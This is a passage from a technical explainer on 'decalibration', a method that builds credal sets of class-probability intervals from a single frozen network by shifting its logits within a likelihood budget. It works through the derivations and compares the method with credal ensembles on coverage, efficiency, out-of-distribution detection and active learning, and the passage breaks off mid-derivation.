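Histogram binning returned 0.7 both for a bin with 14 positives among 20 examples and for one with 14,000 among 20,000. A range of plausible probabilities would distinguish them. The criterion described below, set to the equivalent of 95 per cent confidence, allows any probability from 0.48 to 0.87 for the small bin, but only 0.694 to 0.706 for the large one. Decalibration uses a single trained network to calculate such a range for every class.

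The width of the range reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the right model. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process that generates the data. A single probability can express only aleatoric uncertainty. A doctor who knew that exactly 70 per cent of similar patients had a disease still could not say whether the next patient had it. More examples would narrow the range around 0.7 but would not remove this randomness.

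A credal set can express both parts. It is a convex set of probability distributions, so it contains every mixture of any two of its members. The Bayesian alternative is to give every model a probability, starting from a prior chosen before seeing the data. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, point out that a distribution over models always requires stronger assumptions than a division into plausible and implausible models. For example, Platt's targets come from a uniform prior over probabilities, which is not uniform over logits. A credal set avoids the choice of prior but gives less information, since it doesn't rank the distributions it contains.

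### Relative likelihood

Someone still has to decide which models are plausible. The likelihood $L(h)$ of a model $h$ is the product of the probabilities it gives to the true classes of all the training examples, so its logarithm is the log-likelihood. Relative likelihood compares it with the best model in the family under consideration:

$$\gamma(h) = \frac{L(h)}{\max_{h'} L(h')}.$$

A model counts as plausible if $\gamma(h) \ge \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the likelihood budget, a number between 0 and 1.

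Löhr and colleagues illustrate this with ten draws from a process that gives a positive half the time. Six of the ten are positive, so the best-fitting probability is 0.6. The relative likelihood of the true value, 0.5, is $(0.5/0.6)^6 \times (0.5/0.4)^4 = 0.82$. A budget of 0.9 allows probabilities from 0.53 to 0.67, which excludes the true value, and a budget of 0.8 allows 0.49 to 0.70, which includes it. Lowering the budget $\alpha$ can only add models, so the ranges are nested. A wider range is more likely to contain the true value but is less precise.

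For a classifier, each plausible model gives a whole probability vector for a new input. The lowest and highest values for class $k$ form its plausible interval, $[\underline{p}_k, \overline{p}_k]$, and the intervals together define a credal set:

$$\{p : \underline{p}_k \le p_k \le \overline{p}_k \text{ for every } k\}, \qquad \text{with } \textstyle\sum_k p_k = 1.$$

This set is often larger than necessary. Suppose two plausible models give (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The intervals are then 0.4 to 0.6, 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.2, so the set includes (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), which is not a mixture of the two predictions. Löhr and colleagues accept the extra distributions because intervals simplify later calculations, such as finding the highest entropy in the set.

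### Training an ensemble of plausible networks

Nobody can check every setting of a network's weights, so Löhr and colleagues approximate the plausible models with an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks. They train one network in the usual way and treat it as the best-fitting model. They then choose target relative likelihoods spread evenly between $\alpha$ and 1, and train one further network for each target, stopping when it reaches that target. For a new input, the interval for each class runs from the lowest to the highest probability across the ensemble.

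Early stopping is meant to make the ensemble more varied, because the members of an ordinary ensemble all train to the end and tend to cluster around the best fit, missing much of the plausible range. Early stopping is not enough on its own, because untrained networks all give nearly equal probabilities to every class. The credal set would therefore start small, wrongly indicating little uncertainty before training, and then grow during training.

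Löhr and colleagues therefore set one bias in each network's last layer to 100, so that the network starts by assigning nearly all probability to one class. They use a different class for successive networks. With at least as many networks as classes, the initial credal set covers every possible distribution, and it shrinks as the networks learn.

The method takes a lot of computation. Hofman and colleagues report that training one ResNet-18 network on the CIFAR-10 images took 36 minutes, while an ensemble of ten trained to relative-likelihood targets took 3.5 hours and an ensemble of ten fully trained networks took 5.9 hours. An ensemble also has to run every member on each new input. For a large pretrained model, even one further round of training may be impossible if the developer has not released the weights or the original data.

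The targets are also strict when the training set is large, because the budget applies to the likelihood of the whole set. On 50,000 images, a relative likelihood of 0.95 allows the total log-likelihood to fall by 0.051, so the average log loss can exceed that of the best network by only about 0.000001. A training run must stop at a very precise point to meet such a target.

### Replacing new networks with shifted logits

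Decalibration keeps the relative-likelihood criterion but replaces the ensemble with modified versions of one frozen network. It adds a vector of constants $c = (c_1, \dots, c_K)$ to the logits of every input, as the shift-only calibration map does. If the network's last layer has biases, this is equivalent to adding $c$ to those biases, so training could in principle have produced any of the shifted networks.

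Let $p_{ij}$ be the original probability of class $j$ on example $i$, and let $y_i$ be that example's true class. After the shift, the log of the probability given to the true class changes by $c_{y_i} - \log\sum_j p_{ij}e^{c_j}$. Adding this up over all examples gives the change in log-likelihood:

$$\Delta\ell(c) = \sum_j N_j c_j - \sum_i \log \sum_j p_{ij}\, e^{c_j},$$

where $N_j$ is the number of examples of class $j$. A shift is allowed if

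$$\Delta\ell(c) \ge \log\alpha,$$

which means that the shifted network keeps at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the original likelihood. Hofman and colleagues call the set of allowed shifts $F(\alpha)$. The bounds for class $k$ on a new input $x$ are then

$$\underline{p}_k(x) = \inf_{c \in F(\alpha)} p_k(x; c), \qquad \overline{p}_k(x) = \sup_{c \in F(\alpha)} p_k(x; c),$$

where $p_k(x; c)$ is the probability after the shift. (The infimum and supremum are the lowest and highest values, including ones that the probability only approaches.)

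The method treats the frozen network as the best fit and compares against it. The effect of starting from a miscalibrated network is a separate issue. As with the shift-only map, the method depends on the labels only through the class counts.

### Why upper bounds are easier than lower bounds

As the section on the shift-only map explained, the log-likelihood is concave in the shifts, because its second derivative along any direction $d$ is minus a sum of variances. The same is true of $\Delta\ell$, which differs from it only by a constant, and the allowed set is therefore convex. If $c$ and $c'$ both satisfy the budget, then for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

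$$\Delta\ell\bigl(\lambda c + (1-\lambda)c'\bigr) \ge \lambda\,\Delta\ell(c) + (1-\lambda)\,\Delta\ell(c') \ge \log\alpha,$$

so every shift between them satisfies it too.

The same calculation applies to the new input. The log of its probability for class $k$ is

$$\log p_k(x;c) = \log p_k(x) + c_k - \log\sum_j p_j(x)\,e^{c_j},$$

which is also concave in $c$. Finding the upper bound means finding the highest point of a concave function on a convex set. This is a convex optimization problem, so a search that can no longer improve has found the true maximum.

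The lower bound is the same function's lowest value on the allowed set, which occurs on the boundary. The function may have several local minima, because a class can lose probability to different competitors. Suppose a classifier gives an input probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Shifting the logits by (0, 1, −1) lowers the first probability to 0.30, and so does the opposite shift, (0, −1, 1). Halfway between them is no shift, where the probability is 0.4. A search that moves downhill from there can end on one side even if the other side has a lower value. This problem doesn't arise with two classes, because the lower bound for one class is 1 minus the upper bound for the other.

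### When the allowed set is bounded

Adding the same constant to every logit has no effect, so the shifts need another condition, such as $\sum_j c_j = 0$, to fix that constant. Hofman and colleagues state that the allowed set is then compact (closed and bounded) if at least two classes occur in the data. This is correct when there are only two classes, but with more, every class must occur, as the limit in their proof shows.

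Take shifts $c = sd$ and let $s$ grow. For large $s$, the largest entry of $d$ dominates each sum inside the logarithm, so

$$\Delta\ell(sd) = s\sum_j N_j\,(d_j - d_{\max}) + \text{a bounded term}.$$

The log-likelihood falls without limit along a direction $d$ if some class with $d_j < d_{\max}$ has examples. If every class has examples, this is true for every direction except an equal shift of all logits, which the condition on the sum rules out, so the allowed set is bounded.

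Now suppose there are three classes, but only classes 1 and 2 occur in the data. In the direction $d = (1, 1, -2)$, the entries add up to zero and both classes with examples have $d_j = d_{\max}$. The change in log-likelihood is

$$\Delta\ell(sd) = -\sum_i \log\bigl(p_{i1} + p_{i2} + p_{i3}\,e^{-3s}\bigr),$$

which is positive for every $s > 0$. The shift can grow forever without using any of the budget, because it only takes probability away from a class that never occurs. The lower bound for class 3 is therefore zero, but no finite shift reaches it. This case can arise when the list of possible labels is long and the data are few. Hofman and colleagues treat it correctly in the one-class version of the method, where they allow an infinite endpoint.

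### Shifting one class at a time

The difficulty of the lower bounds led Hofman and colleagues to shift only one class at a time in nearly all their work. To find the interval for class $k$, they add $t$ to its logit and leave the others alone. The new probability is

$$p_k(x;t) = \frac{p_k(x)\,e^t}{1 - p_k(x) + p_k(x)\,e^t},$$

which always rises with $t$. The smallest allowed $t$ therefore gives the lower bound and the largest gives the upper bound, on every input.

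For one class, the change in log-likelihood simplifies to

$$\Delta\ell_k(t) = N_k t - \sum_i \log\bigl(1 - p_{ik} + p_{ik}\,e^t\bigr).$$

$\Delta\ell_k$ equals zero at $t = 0$, and its second derivative is negative everywhere. If class $k$ occurs but is not the only class in the data, $\Delta\ell_k$ falls without limit as $t$ goes to plus or minus infinity. For $\alpha$ below 1, it therefore crosses $\log\alpha$ exactly once on each side of zero, at $t_k^-$ and $t_k^+$, and every shift between them is allowed. If class $k$ never occurs, $t_k^-$ is minus infinity and the lower bound is 0. If every example belongs to class $k$, $t_k^+$ is infinite and the upper bound is 1.

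The whole procedure has three steps:

1. Run the frozen network once on $N$ labelled examples, and store its probabilities and the class counts.
2. For each class $k$, find the two solutions of $\Delta\ell_k(t) = \log\alpha$.
3. For each new input, run the network once and apply the two stored shifts for each class to get its interval.

Step 2 requires solving $2K$ small problems for each value of $\alpha$, which is 20 for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for ImageNet. Bisection would solve each one, but Hofman and colleagues' code uses a general-purpose optimizer from SciPy that starts at zero and searches between −10,000 and 10,000. The same constants apply to every later input, so predicting a credal set takes little more time than an ordinary prediction.

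For example, suppose the allowed shifts are −0.4 to 0.4 for each of three classes, and the network gives a new input probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The plausible intervals are 0.40 to 0.60, 0.22 to 0.39 and 0.14 to 0.27. The credal set contains every distribution whose three probabilities lie within these intervals.

For networks they trained themselves, Hofman and colleagues measure the likelihood on the training set. They cannot do this for a model such as CLIP, which matches images with text descriptions, because its original training data are unavailable. To classify CIFAR-10 test images with CLIP, they use the CIFAR-10 training images instead. The budget then depends on how well the model fits those images rather than its original training data. Since the method needs only logits and labels, the group's software library, probly, provides it as a wrapper around an existing classifier.

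### A worked example with 100 labels

A small case, which does not come from the paper, shows what the budget allows. Suppose a two-class network gives the positive class a probability of 0.6 on all 100 examples, and 60 of them are positive. The network is calibrated on these data, and no shift can improve its likelihood. Adding $t$ to the positive logit changes the log-likelihood by

$$\Delta\ell(t) = 60t - 100\log(0.4 + 0.6e^t).$$

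A logit shift of 0.2 raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.65 and lowers the log-likelihood by 0.47, so the relative likelihood is $e^{-0.47} = 0.62$. The shift is allowed if $\alpha = 0.5$ but not if $\alpha = 0.8$.

Wilks' theorem links the budget to confidence intervals, as Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*. With enough data, and under certain regularity conditions, $-2\log\gamma$ for the true model approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. With one free parameter, a chi-squared variable is below 3.84 with a probability of 95 per cent, which corresponds to a budget of $\alpha = e^{-3.84/2} = 0.147$. In the example, the allowed shifts then run from −0.40 to 0.41, and the plausible interval is 0.50 to 0.69.

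The next table repeats the calculation for other budgets and numbers of examples, with 60 per cent positives each time:

| Budget $\alpha$ | Approximate confidence | 10 examples | 100 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 25% | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.598 to 0.602 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.49 to 0.70 | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.597 to 0.603 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 0.41 to 0.77 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.594 to 0.606 |
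| 0.147 | 95% | 0.30 to 0.85 | 0.50 to 0.69 | 0.590 to 0.610 |

With 100 times as many examples, the interval is about ten times narrower, as a standard error would be. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for 60 positives out of 100, based on the standard error of 0.049, is nearly the same, at 0.50 to 0.70. A budget of 0.95 corresponds to a confidence level of only about 25 per cent.

These confidence levels apply only to a single free shift. With ten classes and all shifts free, there are nine independent parameters, and the 95 per cent budget would be about 0.0002. The theorem also assumes that the true model belongs to the family, so some shift of the frozen network must give the true probabilities. This is a strong assumption for a deep network. The percentages are therefore best read as a guide to the scale of $\alpha$ rather than as a guarantee.

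### Confident networks allow larger shifts

A local approximation shows what determines the size of the allowed shifts. Hofman and colleagues do not give it, but it follows from the first two derivatives of $\Delta\ell_k$ at $t = 0$:

$$\Delta\ell_k(t) \approx t\Bigl(N_k - \sum_i p_{ik}\Bigr) - \frac{t^2}{2}\sum_i p_{ik}(1 - p_{ik}).$$

The first term is zero if the network's probabilities for class $k$ add up to the number of examples in that class. This is the fitting condition for the shift-only map, and a network that already meets it has nothing to gain from a small shift. The allowed range is then approximately

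$$t_k^{\pm} \approx \pm\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\alpha)}{V_k}}, \qquad V_k = \sum_i p_{ik}(1 - p_{ik}).$$

In the example with 100 labels, $V_k = 100 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 24$, and the formula gives ±0.40 at $\alpha = 0.147$, close to the exact endpoints.

More examples increase $V_k$, which reduces the allowed shift. Rare classes have wider ranges because $V_k$ cannot exceed $N_k$ when the first term is zero. For a class with ten examples, the approximate limit at the same budget is at least 0.6 in either direction. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should show both effects.

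The dependence on confidence is less desirable. An example contributes most to $V_k$ when $p_{ik} = 0.5$ and almost nothing when $p_{ik}$ is near 0 or 1. If a network is very confident on its training data, its logits can therefore shift a long way before the likelihood falls much.

Suppose a network labels all 50,000 training images correctly, with 5,000 in each of ten classes. It gives the true class the same probability on every image and divides the rest equally among the other classes. Solving the exact equation at $\alpha = 0.147$ gives these shifts, and the last column shows the resulting interval for a new image on which class $k$ has a probability of 0.5:

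| Probability of the true class in training | Allowed shift | Plausible interval around 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | ±0.06 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| 0.99 | ±0.20 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.999 | ±0.61 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.9999 | ±1.73 | 0.15 to 0.85 |

Every row has the same number of images and the same training accuracy. Only the confidence differs, yet the interval widens from almost zero to most of the possible range.

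One reasonable interpretation is that a network that has nearly memorized its training set has no borderline cases left there, so the set provides little evidence about where its borderline probabilities should lie. But longer training or less weight decay may also cause the confidence, and neither need make the network's predictions on new images any worse. Interval widths from two networks are therefore hard to compare at the same $\alpha$ unless the networks were about equally confident on the data used for the budget.

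### What shifting one class can miss

Hofman and colleagues describe the case where all shifts vary together as an open problem and use the one-class version for practical reasons. The one-class shifts are only part of $F(\alpha)$, so their intervals are never wider than the full ones. The two sets of intervals are equally wide if every example and the new input have the same output, because changing one class's probability then reduces the likelihood least when the ratios between the others stay fixed. When outputs differ, the one-class intervals can be much too narrow.

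The following constructed case shows how. A network with three classes sees 100 examples on which it gives classes 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each, and 10,000 on which it gives 0.5 each to classes 1 and 3. The third probability is practically zero in both groups, and the labels match the probabilities. A new input comes from the first kind, with an output of (0.5, 0.5, 0). At $\alpha = 0.147$, its intervals are:

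| Class | Shifting only that class | Shifting all classes together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

Shifting the logit for class 1 alone changes the predictions on all 10,100 examples, so only a tiny shift fits within the likelihood budget. But only 100 of those examples involve a choice between classes 1 and 2. Shifting the logits for classes 1 and 3 together leaves the predictions on the other 10,000 unchanged, so the budget allows the wider range.

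The two one-class intervals are inconsistent. Class 3 has almost no probability on the new input, so the probabilities of classes 1 and 2 sum to nearly 1, and a range of 0.40 to 0.60 for one implies the same range for the other. Raising the logit of class 2 by 0.39 is within the budget and gives an output of about (0.40, 0.60, 0). The credal set built from the one-class intervals excludes this distribution, although it results from a shift found by the method.

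This inconsistency would be easy to reduce. The algorithm already has $2K$ shifted versions of the network, and each gives a probability for every class. Taking the lowest and highest value for each class over all $2K$ versions would give 0.40 to 0.60 for both classes in this example, with no further optimization. The result could still be narrower than the full range, because the $2K$ versions don't include combinations of shifts.

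Another limitation, even with all combinations, is that two inputs with the same output always get the same intervals, because the shifts are the same for every input. A one-class shift adds $t$ to the log-odds of class $k$, $\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$. With allowed shifts of ±0.4, an output of 0.5 becomes 0.40 to 0.60, and an output of 0.99 becomes 0.985 to 0.993. An image unlike anything in the training set therefore gets a narrow interval if the network is confident about it.

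The 2026 paper by Löhr and colleagues describes cheaper credal methods as limited in how they construct the set, and proposes judging plausibility separately for each new input. Their method compares the network's internal features for the new input with those of every training example, and gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 that is higher for closer matches. The weights of the examples in class $k$ add up to its evidence $e_k$, and the total over all classes is $e$. The best local estimate is $\hat{p}_k = e_k/e$, and the plausible distributions are those that satisfy

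$$\sum_k \hat{p}_k \log\frac{\hat{p}_k}{p_k} \le \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{e}.$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the local estimate to the candidate distribution. The condition is the relative-likelihood criterion for $e$ labels with class shares $\hat{p}_k$, so the columns for 10 and 100 examples in the earlier table also apply here. At $\alpha = 0.147$, a local estimate of 0.6 has an interval of 0.50 to 0.69 if the nearby evidence totals 100, and 0.30 to 0.85 if it totals only 10. However, the method needs the network's features and its training examples at prediction time, whereas decalibration needs only the logits and $2K$ stored numbers.

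## What experiments with decalibration found

A credal set should contain the true probabilities and still be small enough to be informative. Hofman and colleagues measure these two properties separately. Coverage is the share of inputs whose true distribution lies in the credal set. Efficiency is one minus the average width of the plausible intervals:

$$\text{efficiency} = 1 - E\Bigl[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\overline{p}_k(X) - \underline{p}_k(X)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

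Suppose the intervals for three classes are 0.5 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.2. Their average width is 0.17, so the efficiency is 0.83. The set covers a true distribution of (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) but not (0.45, 0.4, 0.15), because every probability must lie within its class's interval. A set that contains all distributions has a coverage of 1 and an efficiency of 0, so a fair comparison needs both numbers.

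Efficiency tends to be high when there are many classes. A network that cannot distinguish cats from dogs might give both classes an interval of 0 to 1 but rule out the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, and its efficiency would still be 0.8.

### Why coverage needs many labels per item

An ordinary test set has one label per item, which gives an outcome but not its probability, so Hofman and colleagues checked coverage on data that many people had labelled. CIFAR-10H has about 51 labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. ChaosNLI has 100 labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs, with each label indicating whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers treated the share of votes for each class as its true probability. They trained the networks on data with one label per item.

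Vote shares are only estimates. If 70 per cent of all people would choose a label, its vote share has a standard error of 0.064 with 51 voters and 0.046 with 100. A narrow interval can therefore contain the true probability but miss the vote share. Unanimous votes also give shares of exactly 1 and 0, which no finite logit shift can produce. Whether such an item counts as covered depends on the tolerance of the check. Hofman and colleagues allow a margin of 0.005 in *probly*.

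### Comparison with ensembles

The competing methods all build credal sets from several networks, 20 in these experiments:

- The credal wrapper takes the lowest and highest probability for each class across an ordinary ensemble.
- Credal ensembling takes all mixtures of the members' predictions, and can first discard the most unusual members.
- Interval networks output lower and upper bounds directly.
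- Credal Bayesian networks start from several different priors.
- The relative-likelihood ensemble, described in the previous section, stops training each member at a target likelihood.

On CIFAR-10, Hofman and colleagues found that decalibration gave better combinations of coverage and efficiency than the credal wrapper, interval networks and credal Bayesian networks. It also beat the relative-likelihood ensemble at high coverage and roughly matched it at medium coverage. The result against the Bayesian networks is weak evidence for decalibration, because those networks were badly miscalibrated. They labelled about 87 per cent of images correctly but had an ECE of about 0.64, so their probabilities were far too spread out.

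No method was best overall on ChaosNLI. Decalibration performed about as well as the relative-likelihood ensemble at high coverage and about as well as credal ensembling at low coverage. It also matched the credal wrapper and interval networks, which reached only low coverage, and it beat the Bayesian networks at $\alpha = 0.95$.

The third data set, QualityMRI, has 310 magnetic resonance images in two quality classes. Decalibration beat the relative-likelihood ensemble and matched the Bayesian networks at $\alpha = 0.4$. Credal ensembling was more efficient but could not reach the high coverage that Hofman and colleagues consider especially important in medicine. The network used for decalibration was right only 49 per cent of the time, and most of the competitors' networks were about as poor. When a two-class network does no better than guessing, a method can reach high coverage only by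 producing very wide intervals, so the results on this data set are weak evidence for any of the methods.

Decalibration's clearest advantage is that changing $\alpha$ alone moves it from small sets with low coverage to large sets with high coverage, without retraining. The credal wrapper, interval networks and Bayesian networks each offer one fixed trade-off between set size and coverage, and the relative-likelihood ensemble requires training new networks for each new $\alpha$. However, the highest coverage is easy to reach. The experiments include $\alpha = 0$, which allows every shift, so the intervals run from 0 to 1 and cover everything regardless of what the network has learned.

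### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A network should have more epistemic uncertainty about kinds of input that were missing from its training data. Hofman and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They mixed CIFAR-10 test images with images from another source and ranked them by epistemic uncertainty, measured as the highest entropy in the credal set minus the lowest. They scored the ranking by AUROC, the probability that a random image from the other source ranks above a random CIFAR-10 test image, which is 0.5 for guessing.

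The unfamiliar images came from five collections: house numbers (SVHN), scenes (Places365), other objects (CIFAR-100 and ImageNet) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

| Method | SVHN | Places365 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decalibration, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 0.303 | 0.389 | 0.335 | 0.325 | 0.338 |
| Decalibration, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 0.415 | 0.428 | 0.440 | 0.404 | 0.435 |
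| Decalibration, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 0.744 | 0.721 | 0.720 | 0.733 | 0.700 |
| Decalibration, $\alpha = 0.95$ | 0.885 | 0.862 | 0.854 | 0.907 | 0.826 |
| Relative-likelihood ensemble, 20 members | 0.917 | 0.910 | 0.901 | 0.945 | 0.878 |
| Credal wrapper, 20 members | 0.957 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.890 |

At $\alpha = 0.95$, decalibration came fairly close to the ensembles but lost to both on every collection. It did beat credal Bayesian networks with five members on all five. (The score at $\alpha = 1$ was slightly higher still, for a reason that the next section explains.)

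The choice of $\alpha$ matters a great deal. At 0.6 and below, every score is under 0.5, so the method tends to rank familiar images as the more uncertain ones. Very large shifts can cause this reversal. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives one of them a probability of 0.6 on an unfamiliar image and 0.99 on a familiar one. The uncertainty measure then takes these values:

| Allowed shift | Unfamiliar image (0.6) | Familiar image (0.99) |
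|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| ±3 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| ±5 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

At ±5, the familiar image's interval runs from 0.40 to 0.9999, so its entropy can range from almost zero to the maximum. The unfamiliar image's interval stays further from 0 and 1, so its lowest entropy is higher. This is only a possible explanation, because a network would have to be extremely confident on its 50,000 training images for the budget to allow such shifts.

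Low values of $\alpha$ give the high coverage that Hofman and colleagues recommend for medicine, but detection works best when $\alpha$ is close to 1. A user who tunes $\alpha$ for coverage may therefore get a useless detector.

Two other methods that use a single network also did well. Evidential deep learning, which trains a network to output a distribution over probability vectors, scored 0.938 on SVHN but requires retraining. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits a Gaussian to each class's internal features and measures how unusual a new input's features are. Using the same trained ResNet-18 as decalibration, it scored 0.973 on SVHN. It beat decalibration at $\alpha = 0.95$ on every collection except Fashion-MNIST. Hofman and colleagues reply that DDU needs the network's features and measures how familiar an input is, not how far the predicted probabilities could be wrong. That distinction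 is fair, but it also makes detection an indirect test of a credal set, as they acknowledge.

### A later benchmark of detection

In November 2026, an overlapping group of researchers tested decalibration again in *probly*, alongside more than 20 other methods. This benchmark included a comparison missing from the original detection experiments, the uncertainty of the same kind of network with no credal set at all:

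| Training data and unfamiliar images | Unmodified network | Decalibration, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar images | 0.872 | 0.616 |
| CIFAR-10, very different images | 0.912 | 0.600 |
| ImageNet, similar images | 0.777 | 0.644 |
| ImageNet, very different images | 0.779 | 0.678 |

Hofman and colleagues also tested selective prediction, in which a classifier declines to label its most uncertain inputs. The score is the accuracy on the remaining inputs, averaged as the share of declined inputs grows. On ImageNet, decalibration scored 0.860, the lowest of all the methods, compared with 0.927 for the unmodified network.

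These results probably understate what the method can do, because detection had already failed at values of $\alpha$ around 0.5 in the original experiments. But a better setting may not be enough to beat the unmodified network. On CIFAR-100 images, the unmodified ResNet-18 scored 0.872 in the benchmark, compared with 0.854 for decalibration at $\alpha = 0.95$ in the earlier experiments. The two figures come from different training runs, so the small difference is not conclusive. There is no evidence so far that decalibration improves detection over the network's own probabilities, whereas the credal wrapper did so on both training sets.

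No independent group appears to have repeated either set of experiments by early December 2026. The code for both is public.

### Computing cost

The previous section gave some of the training times on CIFAR-10. Hofman and colleagues also timed the other ensembles and the predictions, with ten members in each ensemble:

| Method | Training (seconds) | Prediction (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Decalibration | 2,136 | 1.5 |
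| Relative-likelihood ensemble | 12,676 | 11.5 |
| Credal wrapper, credal ensembling | 21,363 | 11.4 |
| Interval networks | 24,997 | 11.4 |
| Credal Bayesian networks | 29,797 | 12.7 |

Decalibration therefore trains 6 to 14 times faster and predicts about eight times faster. The saving in this comparison is roughly one order of magnitude, though Hofman and colleagues describe it as "orders of magnitude". Their description is more accurate for someone who already has a trained network, because all 2,136 seconds are spent training it.

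### TabPFN and random-forest truths

Decalibration takes little computation, which matters most for large pretrained models. TabPFN, one of the tabular models in the CalArena benchmark, was trained on about 130 million synthetic data sets. It takes a new table's labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the labels of the remaining rows without changing its weights. Hofman and colleagues applied decalibration to TabPFN on every data set with more than two classes in TabArena, a collection of real tables.

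These tables have only one label per row, so Hofman and colleagues constructed true distributions. They trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, on each table and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They limited the trees to a depth of five to keep these probabilities from being too close to 0 or 1. They then drew new labels from the probabilities, gave TabPFN these labels in place of the real ones, and checked whether its credal sets contained the forest's probabilities on test rows.

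The sets were small and often contained the forest's distribution. This design has the advantage that the truth is known exactly, unlike with a vote share. But a forest of shallow trees may be much easier or harder to learn than the process behind the real labels, so coverage on real data could differ. The experiment also included no competing methods, because they would require training TabPFN several times.

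A second experiment used the credal sets to choose which rows to label. TabPFN started with $2K$ labelled rows, where $K$ is the number of classes, and in each round received labels for the $2K$ most uncertain remaining rows. At $\alpha = 0.8$, its accuracy rose faster than with randomly chosen rows. Hofman and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on three tables and found that lower values did worse, which they attribute to very large sets making all rows look similarly uncertain.

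Random choice is a weak competitor, however. Margin sampling is a standard alternative that needs no credal set and picks the inputs where the top two probabilities are closest. Hofman and colleagues included it in *probly*, using ordinary networks instead of TabPFN. The scores are average accuracies over all rounds:

| How inputs are chosen | Handwritten letters | Synthetic table | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
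| At random | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Decalibration, epistemic uncertainty | 0.944 | 0.830 | 0.800 |
| Decalibration, total uncertainty | 0.944 | 0.857 | 0.813 |
| Margin sampling | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |

Decalibration beat random choice on two of the three data sets but did not beat margin sampling on any of them. Most other uncertainty methods also failed to beat margin sampling on the two tabular data sets. TabPFN might behave differently, but its advantage over random choice could come from its ordinary probabilities rather than the width of its intervals.

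### CLIP and its relatives

CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions. To use it as a classifier, Hofman and colleagues wrote a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and used the image's similarity to each caption as the logit for that class. They did the same with two newer models of this kind, SigLIP and SigLIP-2. On CIFAR-10, CLIP labelled 89 per cent of test images correctly, SigLIP 92 per cent and SigLIP-2 94 per cent.

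The likelihood budget came from the CIFAR-10 training images because CLIP's training data was unavailable. The credal sets of all three models achieved both high coverage and high efficiency on CIFAR-10H. This shows that the method works on models that are too large to retrain, but the budget requires labelled examples of the task as well as captions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 labelled training images. A new task might have only a few hundred, which would make the intervals much wider.

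Individual images show what the intervals can add. CLIP mislabelled a ship standing out of the water in a dock, but its intervals were wide for all ten classes and reached highest for ship, truck and automobile. Another image showed an animal that human labellers split between cat and dog. CLIP chose cat, and its credal set contained the human split. With captions in Swahili, CLIP's accuracy fell to 9 per cent, about the level of guessing, and on an example image of a bird its intervals were wide for every class. (Swahili uses the same word for bird and aeroplane.)

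Decalibration tends to give a confident prediction a narrow interval even when the prediction is wrong. In a test on skin images, BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on figures from medical articles, classified 46 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 25 per cent for CLIP. But on one image of a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, BiomedCLIP gave the wrong label with high confidence and narrow intervals, while CLIP gave the right label with wider intervals.

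## How calibration and decalibration differ, and what they share

Decalibration uses the same logit shifts as the shift-only calibration map, but for a different purpose. Temperature scaling makes a correction that no logit shift can make.

| | Shift-only calibration | Temperature scaling | Decalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which class shifts fit the labels best? | How confident should the network be overall? | How far can each probability move and still fit the labels? |
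| Parameters | One shift per class | One temperature | One shift per class, varied one at a time |
| Criterion | Highest likelihood | Highest likelihood | At least $\alpha$ times the network's likelihood |
| Data | Held-out calibration set | Held-out calibration set | Normally the training set |
| Output | One probability per class | One probability per class | An interval per class |
| Predicted class | Can change | Never changes | Stays the same, but the credal set may include distributions that favour another class |
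| Test of success | Lower loss on new data | Lower loss on new data | Small sets that contain the true distribution |

Decalibration does not change the predicted class because it adds a credal set to the network's ordinary probabilities without replacing them. The wrapper in probly returns the two separately.

Hofman and colleagues write that calibration methods can capture only aleatoric uncertainty. But on the two tabular data sets in their benchmark, these methods were better at choosing which examples to label than the methods designed to express epistemic uncertainty, perhaps because labels are most useful near the boundary between classes, where aleatoric uncertainty is high.

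### One likelihood curve

Adding $t$ to the logit of one class $k$ on every labelled example changes the log-likelihood by $\Delta\ell_k(t)$. This function is concave, so it has a single peak, at $t^*$. Calibration uses the shift $t^*$, where the predicted probabilities for class $k$ add up to the number of examples with that label. Decalibration keeps every shift for which $\Delta\ell_k(t)$ is at least $\log\alpha$.

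Near its peak the curve is roughly a parabola:

$$\Delta\ell_k(t) \approx g - \frac{V}{2}(t - t^*)^2.$$

Here $g$ is the height of the peak, which is the log-likelihood that calibration would gain, and $V$ is the sum of $p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})$ over the examples after the shift $t^*$. Setting the curve equal to $\log\alpha$ gives the two ends of the allowed range:

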